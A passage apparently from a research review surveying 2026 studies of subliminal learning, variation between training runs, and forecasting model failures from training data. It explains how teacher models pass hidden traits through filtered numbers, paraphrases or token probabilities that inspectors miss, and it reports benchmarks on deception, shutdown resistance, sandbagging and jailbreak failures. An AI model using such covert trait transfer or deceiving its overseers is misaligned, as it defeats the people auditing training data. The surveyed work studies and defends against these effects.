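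The shared starting weights matter because they make J the same for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that this turns the product into a square. In two networks with different starting weights, weights in the same position can have unrelated functions. Copying the teacher's numbers might then change the student's weights without consistently affecting its favorite animal.

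However, the theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

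The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the steps that would have taught it digits. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student had evidently learned to read digits through many tiny changes in the same direction.

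The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer, because ‖JΔ‖² can be zero or very small. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained image classifiers on both digits and clothing, then taught the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the same weights as their teachers but copied only their answers about digits. In one simple type of network, students made this mistake about 41% as often as their teachers. In another common type, they almost never made it, apparently because the network handled digits and clothing separately.

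### Sentences that keep their meaning

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, but developers often have models rewrite ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a trait could pass through paraphrases that kept the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those with very high scores and no words connected with the animal.

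The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each. For comparison, they trained other copies on paraphrases from a teacher with no instruction about animals. Copies trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison copies did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but less than four for elephants, wolves and owls. The result for owls could have been due to chance.

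Next, the researchers had the same kind of teacher paraphrase insults about its favorite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by the neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the increase.

A second model checked the paraphrases and rejected only 1% to 2% of them. Gisler and colleagues read the rejected paraphrases of insults about dolphins and found seven in which the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult. They also looked for unusually common words. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use made sense in context, as in a description of a sound wave. The researchers can't rule out subtler differences in meaning, and they did not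 have people check a broader sample. Still, someone who read the insulting paraphrases would probably have expected the student to like dolphins less, but it came to like them more.

### Transfer between different models

The original study found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Later experiments usually found a similar limit. For example, *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was 97.6% accurate at counting letters in words. A student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

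Harmless-looking data can also pass a preference between different model families, though more weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

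Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small pretrained models with no post-training and tried many training settings. The table shows how often a student favored the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose in those cases.

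| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

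Transfer can occur between models that don't share starting weights, but it is usually weak. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also made the student models worse at predicting ordinary text.

The same-model advantage was much less consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, a common way to train small models from larger ones. In these experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had removed text that mentioned bears. An inspector who read only the text would have missed the signal, which was in the probabilities.

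Natural language may also carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered text transferred preferences across model families. But Gisler and colleagues point out that in one of these studies the text was still somewhat associated with the trait, so a careful reader might have detected it.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what in the data carries the trait. One early proposal was token entanglement, the idea that making a certain number more probable also makes a certain animal more probable. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that later work cast doubt on this by showing that traits still transferred when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled. That work traced most of the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens,"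 places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of numbers can sometimes be enough to transfer a trait. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced all the numbers in another model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the teacher's numbers had removed most of the effect. Even where frequencies carry the trait, a person who noticed that 47 appeared unusually often would have no way to know that the trait involved dogs.

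Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and Blank and colleagues found that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this shift from the teacher, almost none of the trait transferred. They could also predict which animal preferences would transfer by adding each animal's shift directly to an untrained student and seeing whether its preference changed.

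Hadley and Gultepe only partly agree. Their student models learned such a shift when the researchers changed the teacher's internal activity directly, but not when they gave the teacher a written instruction. They suggest that the link between animals and numbers comes from accidental connections inside the model, because adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if the link came from meaning, such as cats leading to nines because of the saying about nine lives.

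The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) both report transfer when researchers trained all of a model's weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each list of numbers was with the teacher's hidden instruction than without it. This measure barely predicted the effect of a single training step, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they grouped the lists by this measure and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Inspecting examples one at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal their effect on a model, even with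 a good measure.

### Using the model as a detector

A student can learn the trait, so the data must contain information about it. Hu and colleagues use the model itself to recover that information. If a teacher wrote the data while following a hidden instruction, the same model should predict the data best when it has that instruction too. For any other instruction s,

average error with s = H + KL(s)

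H is the unavoidable error from randomness in the teacher's writing. KL(s) measures how far the model's predictions with instruction s are from the teacher's predictions, and it is zero when s is the teacher's instruction. In tests with a Qwen model, the average error was 0.516 with the default instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's instruction.

There are too many possible instructions to try them all. The researchers' method, SALVE, first replaces the words of the instruction with adjustable numbers and trains those numbers until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to repeat its instruction in words, building the answer a sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that most reduce the prediction error. Of the 20 instructions SALVE recovered from the number datasets, 18 named the right animal.

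SALVE also named the animal in datasets that barely changed the student's behavior. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE generally started to name the animal at about the same concentration at which the student started to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had changed the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving the teacher an instruction. It had mixed results on real preference data that the researchers had selected to carry a hidden trait. When it used a Qwen model, SALVE recovered only an instruction to be friendly and playful from one set that made models sycophantic.

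*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method that uses several datasets from the same teacher model. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task. Researchers therefore look for directions in which the average change is large compared with the variance.

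Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average (5 versus 1), but its variance is 6, while the trait's is about 0.0067. Dividing the average by the variance therefore gives 0.83 for the skill and 150 for the trait. Researchers can then amplify the change in the trait's direction until the model starts to mention owls, for example, in unrelated answers.

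Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without telling the method what to look for. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also requires fine-tuning a model on each dataset, so it is closer to a trial run than to a forecast from the data. Other researchers have tried to forecast such effects without fine-tuning, using a model's average internal activity on a dataset.

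### What provenance adds

Both methods work best when researchers know where the data came from. SALVE is most reliable on the model that wrote the data, and STIFLE needs datasets from a single teacher. Knowing which model wrote a dataset also allows a much simpler check. Before training another model on the data, a developer can ask the model that wrote it about its favorite animal, or test it for deception. Gisler and colleagues suggest this as a possible safeguard where filters fail. Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Live Science, write that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data."

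The record also shows whether the teacher and student share a base model. If they do, a forecaster should take the risk more seriously. Shared base models are common because developers often train a new version of a model on answers from an earlier one. The EU's disclosure form would not always reveal a shared base, because developers don't have to name their own unreleased models, which are especially likely to share a base with the new one.

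A useful record of training data would include the exact version of the model that generated it and the full prompt, because the model's name is not always enough. In the paraphrase experiments, the dolphin-loving teacher and the neutral teacher were both GPT-4.1 nano and differed only in their instructions. Someone who tested GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction to love dolphins would have found nothing unusual.

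Testing the teacher can also give the wrong idea of what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that included statements expressing a love of bears. Teachers trained with these statements at the beginning of each document, rather than the end, showed about as strong a preference for bears, but their students acquired much less of it. Knowing how the teacher had been trained, as well as how it behaved, would have helped to predict what the student learned.

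Sometimes the student's preference shifts toward a related trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher that its favorite color was emerald, and the student's probability of answering "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald." In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's. This is less surprising because each trait had 29 competitors, but in 508 cases a closely related answer gained more than the teacher's. A forecaster who tested the teacher should therefore expect a shift toward similar traits as well as the exact one.

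Provenance is hardest to establish for web text. Pages rarely record which model wrote them, and someone could deliberately publish harmless-looking data that carries a harmful trait. None of these studies measured whether people with provenance records made better forecasts than people with only the data. The owl experiment would be an easy place to start testing this. One group of forecasters could receive only the numbers, and another could also receive the teacher and its instructions.

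## How much does behavior vary when the training data stay the same?

Suppose a forecaster knew every document in a model's training data, who or what wrote it, and how the developers processed it. The forecaster still couldn't fully predict the model, because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data produce two different models. If B is a score for some behavior and D is the training data, the variation in B across many models has two parts:

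Var(B) = Var(E[B | D]) + E[Var(B | D)]

Var(E[B | D]) is how much the average behavior differs from one dataset to another. Someone who understood the data perfectly could predict all of this variation. E[Var(B | D)] is how much runs on the same dataset differ from each other, and studying the data can't reduce it.

### What a random seed changes

Before training starts, software sets the model's weights to small random values and shuffles the data. Both depend on the random seed, so runs with different seeds start from different weights and go through the documents in a different order. Small differences can then grow, because each update depends on all the earlier ones.

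*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared these two sources of chance in a 300-million-parameter model, using five runs for each comparison. The final prediction error had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Five runs give only rough estimates, but changing either source alone seems to produce almost as much variation as changing both.

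Even publishing the seed would not make a run exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the chip does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. The chips that train large models don't always add numbers in the same order.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model twice, using the original seed, starting weights and data order. They then gave all their models, including some from runs with different seeds, the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 prompts that try to get around safeguards. Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation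 of 0.985. The correlation was only 0.844 between runs with the same seed, and 0.814 between runs with different seeds. Knowing the seed as well as the data would therefore have improved predictions of these failures only slightly.

### What varies and what stays the same

The first large study of repeated pretraining was *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different seeds. In one test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people's jobs. Accuracy was similar for every seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but gender bias varied widely. The researchers measured bias as the correlation between the model's gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those occupations in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending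 on the pretraining seed.

The effect of changing the data was more consistent than the bias itself. The researchers trained each model a little further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar words. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the models from most seeds improved. A forecaster could have predicted the direction of this change without knowing how biased any particular model was. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 3 billion parameters. Training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining had about the same average effect with all three seeds, although recall of exact text improved with only two.

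van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with the original models, this gave ten runs of each size, or fifty in all. Average accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but the models often chose different answers to the same question. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

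κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Someone who used one model's answers to predict the other's would then be wrong more than a third of the time, even if the two had the same overall score.

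Two of the ten largest models were outliers. Their training error spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply, although they had trained on the same documents with the same settings as the other eight. Statistics about their weights became unusual long before their accuracy fell, but the researchers could reliably predict final accuracy from these statistics only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

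Measured gender bias also varied a lot in this study. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that their tests were unreliable, partly because some are small, and that the models differed less than their scores did. Some of a trait's apparent unpredictability may therefore come from the test. For BERT, however, Sellam and colleagues traced a large part of the variation to the pretraining seed.

Larger models also vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models on many tests differed greatly between seeds, even with the same data order. Their ability to predict Wikipedia text was relatively stable.

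Runs agree best on ordinary next-word prediction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared models of three designs, trained on two corpora. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that runs agreed more reliably on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words. Late in training, runs of larger models became more alike again, but runs of the smallest models did not.

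### How one dataset can fit two rules

Two models can predict ordinary text almost equally well but behave differently on new kinds of input, because several rules can fit the same data. For example, a model learning to turn statements into questions might move the first helping verb, such as "does", to the front, or it might move the main clause's helping verb.

| Statement | Move the first verb | Move the main verb |
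|---|---|---|
| Some unicorns do move. | Do some unicorns move? | Do some unicorns move? |
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

If the training questions all resemble the top two rows, both rules answer them correctly, so the training error is the same for both. Only a sentence like the one in the bottom row shows which rule the model has learned. The examples about false inventions in Tülu 3's data were ambiguous in the same way. A careful reader could notice such an ambiguity but might not know which rule the model would learn in a particular run.

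### Which mixtures make runs agree

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied whether the rest of the training data affects this choice. They trained small models from scratch on 50,000 ambiguous questions and, in most experiments, 50,000 statements that the models only had to copy. They varied the statements and trained 50 models on each mixture.

Some statements were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. Nearby words are usually enough to predict a verb in a right-branching sentence. In a center-embedded one, the model has to keep track of the subject through a clause of varying length, which makes it more likely to represent the structure of the sentence.

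Every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly. The table shows what happened on test sentences that separate the two rules.

| Statements in the training data | Behavior on the separating sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No model learned the main-verb rule |
| All right-branching | Models followed neither rule consistently |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Models consistently moved the first verb |
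| More even mixtures | Many runs were unstable, and the stable ones split between the rules |
| 1% right-branching, 99% center-embedded | Models were much less likely to learn the main-verb rule than with no right-branching statements |
| All center-embedded | Models strongly favored the main-verb rule |

To measure instability, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and averaged the changes in accuracy:

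TV = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous test|

A model that stays at 100% has a TV of 0, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6. Models with stable accuracy always ended near 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one rule. The others kept switching, so their results also depended on when training stopped. Mixtures with substantial amounts of both kinds of statement produced more unstable runs.

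The variety of the statements also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures in the center-embedded statements, ignoring the particular words. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models memorized patterns instead of learning a general rule. A model that had copied statements with only one structure applied the main-verb rule to similar sentences but did no better than chance on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, runs were unstable and differed from one another. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the main-verb rule.

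The researchers also trained models on data in which 99% of the statements were right-branching, and changed only the structures of the other 1%, about 500 of the 100,000 training examples. The same three patterns appeared, except that the models with the most varied data settled on moving the first verb. A reader who checked 100 random examples would have had about a 39% chance of seeing any of those 500.

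These experiments offer the best available explanation of how curating training data could make models more predictable. A developer who controls the data could remove examples that favor a competing rule, or add enough variety to make memorization difficult. Models from different training runs would then be more likely to behave alike.

But data that people can audit doesn't necessarily have the mixture of sentence structures that makes models stable. A small, carefully checked dataset might contain only ten structures and produce unstable models, while an unaudited web crawl contains far more structures. Training runs can also agree on the wrong rule. For example, nearly all of the models trained on 99% right-branching statements could be predictably wrong.

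A later study also suggests that good data makes the desired result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds per mixture and twice as many training steps. Even when all the statements were center-embedded, the models split between the two rules. The researchers suggest that the data may not have been varied enough.

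Larger models trained on the same data still behaved differently from one another in this task. When 90% of the statements were center-embedded, most models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models each applied a rule more consistently, but they varied more in which rule they applied. All these models were small and trained on artificial sentences, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold at larger scale or with many tasks.

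### Abilities that appear in some runs and not others

Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in other abilities. They trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. All the one-layer models failed. At many larger sizes, models that differed only in their random seeds formed two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did poorly.

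This may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The average score at a given size is

average = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of successful runs, s is their average score, and f is the average score of the failed runs. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and p rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The average rises only from 36% to 54%, but the most common result jumps from 0% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size may see a sudden breakthrough where the probability of success has changed gradually.

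To test larger models without pretraining them repeatedly, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further. The training data mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the results depended on the share of MMLU questions:

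| Share of MMLU questions | Results across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format |
| 10% | Some models scored near 0%, and others scored 25% (chance) or more |
| More than 20% | All the models scored around chance or better |

With the 10% mixture, a forecaster could at best estimate the probability of each outcome. The outcome was much easier to predict with more MMLU questions or with a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters. All 80 models of that size scored around chance or better with the 10% mixture.

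The split remained when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers, so it was not just a result of marking answers right or wrong. Yet the models' errors on the training data formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who monitored only those errors would not have noticed that some runs had failed to learn the format.

### How much of the variation comes from the data

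Chang and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of a model's behavior its training data explains. They started with the 1-billion-parameter *DataDecide* models, which were pretrained on 25 corpora, with three runs per corpus. They applied the same safety training to each model with two different seeds, which produced 150 models, and compared how often each failed to refuse harmful requests.

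| Source of variation | Share of the variance in failure rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run on the same corpus | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Order of the safety training data | 19% | 11% to 37% |

If the estimate of 49% is right, knowing the average failure rate for each corpus could reduce the typical forecasting error by about 29%, because the remaining error is √0.51, or about 0.71, of the original. Given the wide interval, the reduction could be as small as 6% or as large as 45%. The share of variation explained by the corpus would also be higher if the researchers compared corpora that differed more from each other.

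When the researchers compared two corpora by testing one model from each, the result contradicted the average over all six models from each corpus in 23.4% of cases.

Knowing the corpus helped to predict how often a model would fail, but hardly helped to predict which prompts it would fail on. The correlation between models was 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 if they came from different runs on the same corpus, and 0.779 if they came from different corpora. A forecaster who wants to know which prompts a model will fail on would therefore do better to test another model from the same pretraining run. Chang and colleagues studied only small models and one kind of behavior, so these results may not apply to larger models or other traits.

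In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases in OLMo-7B and T5-11B, including anchoring, in which a model chooses a higher number after a question that mentions a high number. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, with three random seeds for each combination. The resulting models had more similar biases if they shared a pretrained model than if they shared fine-tuning data. Changing the seed had a moderate effect on average, but for some biases one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher score.

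This shows that a forecaster who reads only the fine-tuning data can miss a major influence, but not that the pretraining data caused the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the starting model matters. They could use a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, which combines 17 starting models with 32 fine-tuning datasets, offers another way to separate the influence of the starting model from that of the fine-tuning data.

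### Causes outside the corpus

When developers train models of different sizes on the same data, the effect of size is often hard to predict. Prediction error usually falls smoothly as models grow, so researchers try to use it to forecast scores on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, showed no clear trend, or got worse as prediction error fell.

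Seemingly minor choices also changed the forecasts. When Lourie and colleagues measured prediction error on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of the C4 and RedPajama corpora reversed on a test of answering questions about a conversation. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same corpora. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. Some of the irregular trends may also come from chance differences between runs, like those in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

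Reinforcement learning can turn a rare habit into a common one, because the model keeps training on its own answers. Suppose a habit appears in one answer in 1,000, and each update raises its odds by 5%. After 200 updates it would appear in about 95% of answers. If, by chance, the habit did not appear in the early answers, the scoring system could not reward it. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread through a similar process.

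Chance affects reinforcement learning too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to using it on language models, warns against relying on one random seed when a measurement is noisy. It also advises developers who can't reproduce a result to check for changes in their software before blaming the seed. A complete record of the prompts and rewards would not reveal those software changes.

Even a finished model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually chooses each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Larsen in which this randomness changed whether a model refused or complied on about a quarter of prompts.

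Developers can also change a product's behavior after training by adding hidden instructions. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO." OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the images more diverse without changing the model. Someone who had studied the training images might have predicted the model's bias but would have been wrong about the pictures users received.

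## Can behavior be forecast by reading the data before training?

Random variation between training runs limits the accuracy of any forecast from data, but a forecaster who reads the data might still do much better than one who doesn't. Several studies in 2026 asked forecasters to predict a model's behavior from its training data, without seeing the trained model, and then checked their answers.

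### Building questions with known answers

In the most direct test, *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning would make a failure more common. The questions combine 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, resisting shutdown, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

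Ten of the datasets have a deliberate flaw in one subject. In the finance dataset, for instance, the assistant predicts exact price changes without admitting uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that clearly had the flaw but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six other datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real collections of post-training data, Dolci and UltraChat. In ten of those 16, the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the examples with flawed ones.

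To measure each failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of them misaligned. In one question about sycophancy, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises their instinct. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

A failure counted as having emerged only if the increase in misaligned answers was statistically significant and also exceeded a threshold:

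threshold = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after the same model was trained on the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K separately for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold no more than about 5% of the time. For example, if harmless data raised sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K were 3, the threshold would be 1.7 points. This rule stops forecasters from earning credit for predicting changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

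About 15% of the failures that emerged from flawed or mixed data involved a rise of less than one percentage point. These small rises do not explain the main results, which improved slightly when the researchers left out rises of less than two points.

Chen and colleagues used the 12 weaker models to build their forecasters and kept the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for the test. They also held back nine datasets, so each of the 426 test questions involved both a model and a dataset that were new to the forecasters. The failure emerged in 95 of those questions, or 22%.

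### Asking a model to read the data

The simplest forecaster is a leading AI model that reads some of the data and estimates the probability that a failure will emerge. Chen and colleagues tested 17 such models. They gave each one 100 training examples, a definition of the failure with sample questions, the target model's failure rates before fine-tuning, and the rule for deciding whether a failure had emerged.

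The results were poor, with AUROC ranging from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Target models forecasting their own behavior had an AUROC of 0.448.

Showing the forecasters more data did not help. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 between 50 and 350 examples on a smaller set of questions, and both did best with 100.

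Past results were more useful than the training examples. A forecaster who ignored the data and ranked cases only by how often each failure had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs would have an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models did not have this record. But when the researchers showed three of them how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results, so a single trial run on a weaker model may help a forecaster more than a hundred examples do.

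### A forecaster with four signals

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into parts. Their system uses four signals, all available before the target model trains on the new data.

The past rate is how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets. Some failures are much more common than others regardless of the dataset.

The specific push measures how consistently the dataset would teach the failure in question. An auditor model, GPT-5, searches the dataset, reads roughly 100 to 200 examples, and writes a report of up to 200 words on any troubling patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw examples, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherent and deliberate the bad behavior looks, as opposed to random mistakes. The system averages five such scores.

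The broad push is the highest of these scores across all 16 failures. It is meant to capture emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after narrow training. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that emerged.

The starting rate is how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns the four signals into a probability:

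z = −1.97 + 0.96 × past rate + 2.40 × broad push − 0.50 × specific push − 0.19 × starting rate

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If both the broad and the specific push are one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. If the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast is 71%.

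The specific push has a negative weight because the two push scores are highly correlated (0.97). The regression gives one score too much weight and offsets the excess with a negative weight on the other. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that data aimed at a failure makes the failure less likely. When the researchers dropped the specific push, the forecasts were just as good.

The full system had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. By comparison, a constant forecast of 22% scores about 0.17. A skill score measures how much of that error a forecaster removes:

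skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

With unrounded figures, this is 1 − 0.134/0.173, or about 0.23, so the system removed a little over a fifth of the error.

Both the signals and the regression mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than always answering 22%. This suggests that leading models did poorly from the data alone partly because they misestimate how often these failures occur. Their rankings from the data alone were also poor, so they also fail to extract the right signals without help.

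### What reading the data adds

The claim that access to the data helps depends on how well the system would have done without it. Chen and colleagues tested this by refitting the regression without the signals that come from reading the data. The skill scores below are calculated from their Brier scores.

| What the forecaster uses | Reads the data? | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
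| The same 22% for every case | No | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0% |
| Past rate | No | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Past rate and starting rate | No | 0.736 | 0.148 | 15% |
| Past rate, starting rate and broad push | Yes | 0.802 | 0.133 | 23% |

Reading the data lowered the Brier score by about 10%, from 0.148 to 0.133, and raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.802. Reading accounted for a little over a third of the total improvement over a constant forecast, and records of how often models fail accounted for the rest.

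These averages understate the value of reading for a developer choosing between datasets. For a given model and failure, the past rate and the starting rate are the same for every dataset. A forecaster with only those two numbers would have to give every dataset the same probability, so the AUROC would be 0.5. When Chen and colleagues compared cases of the same failure across different models and datasets, reading raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.800.

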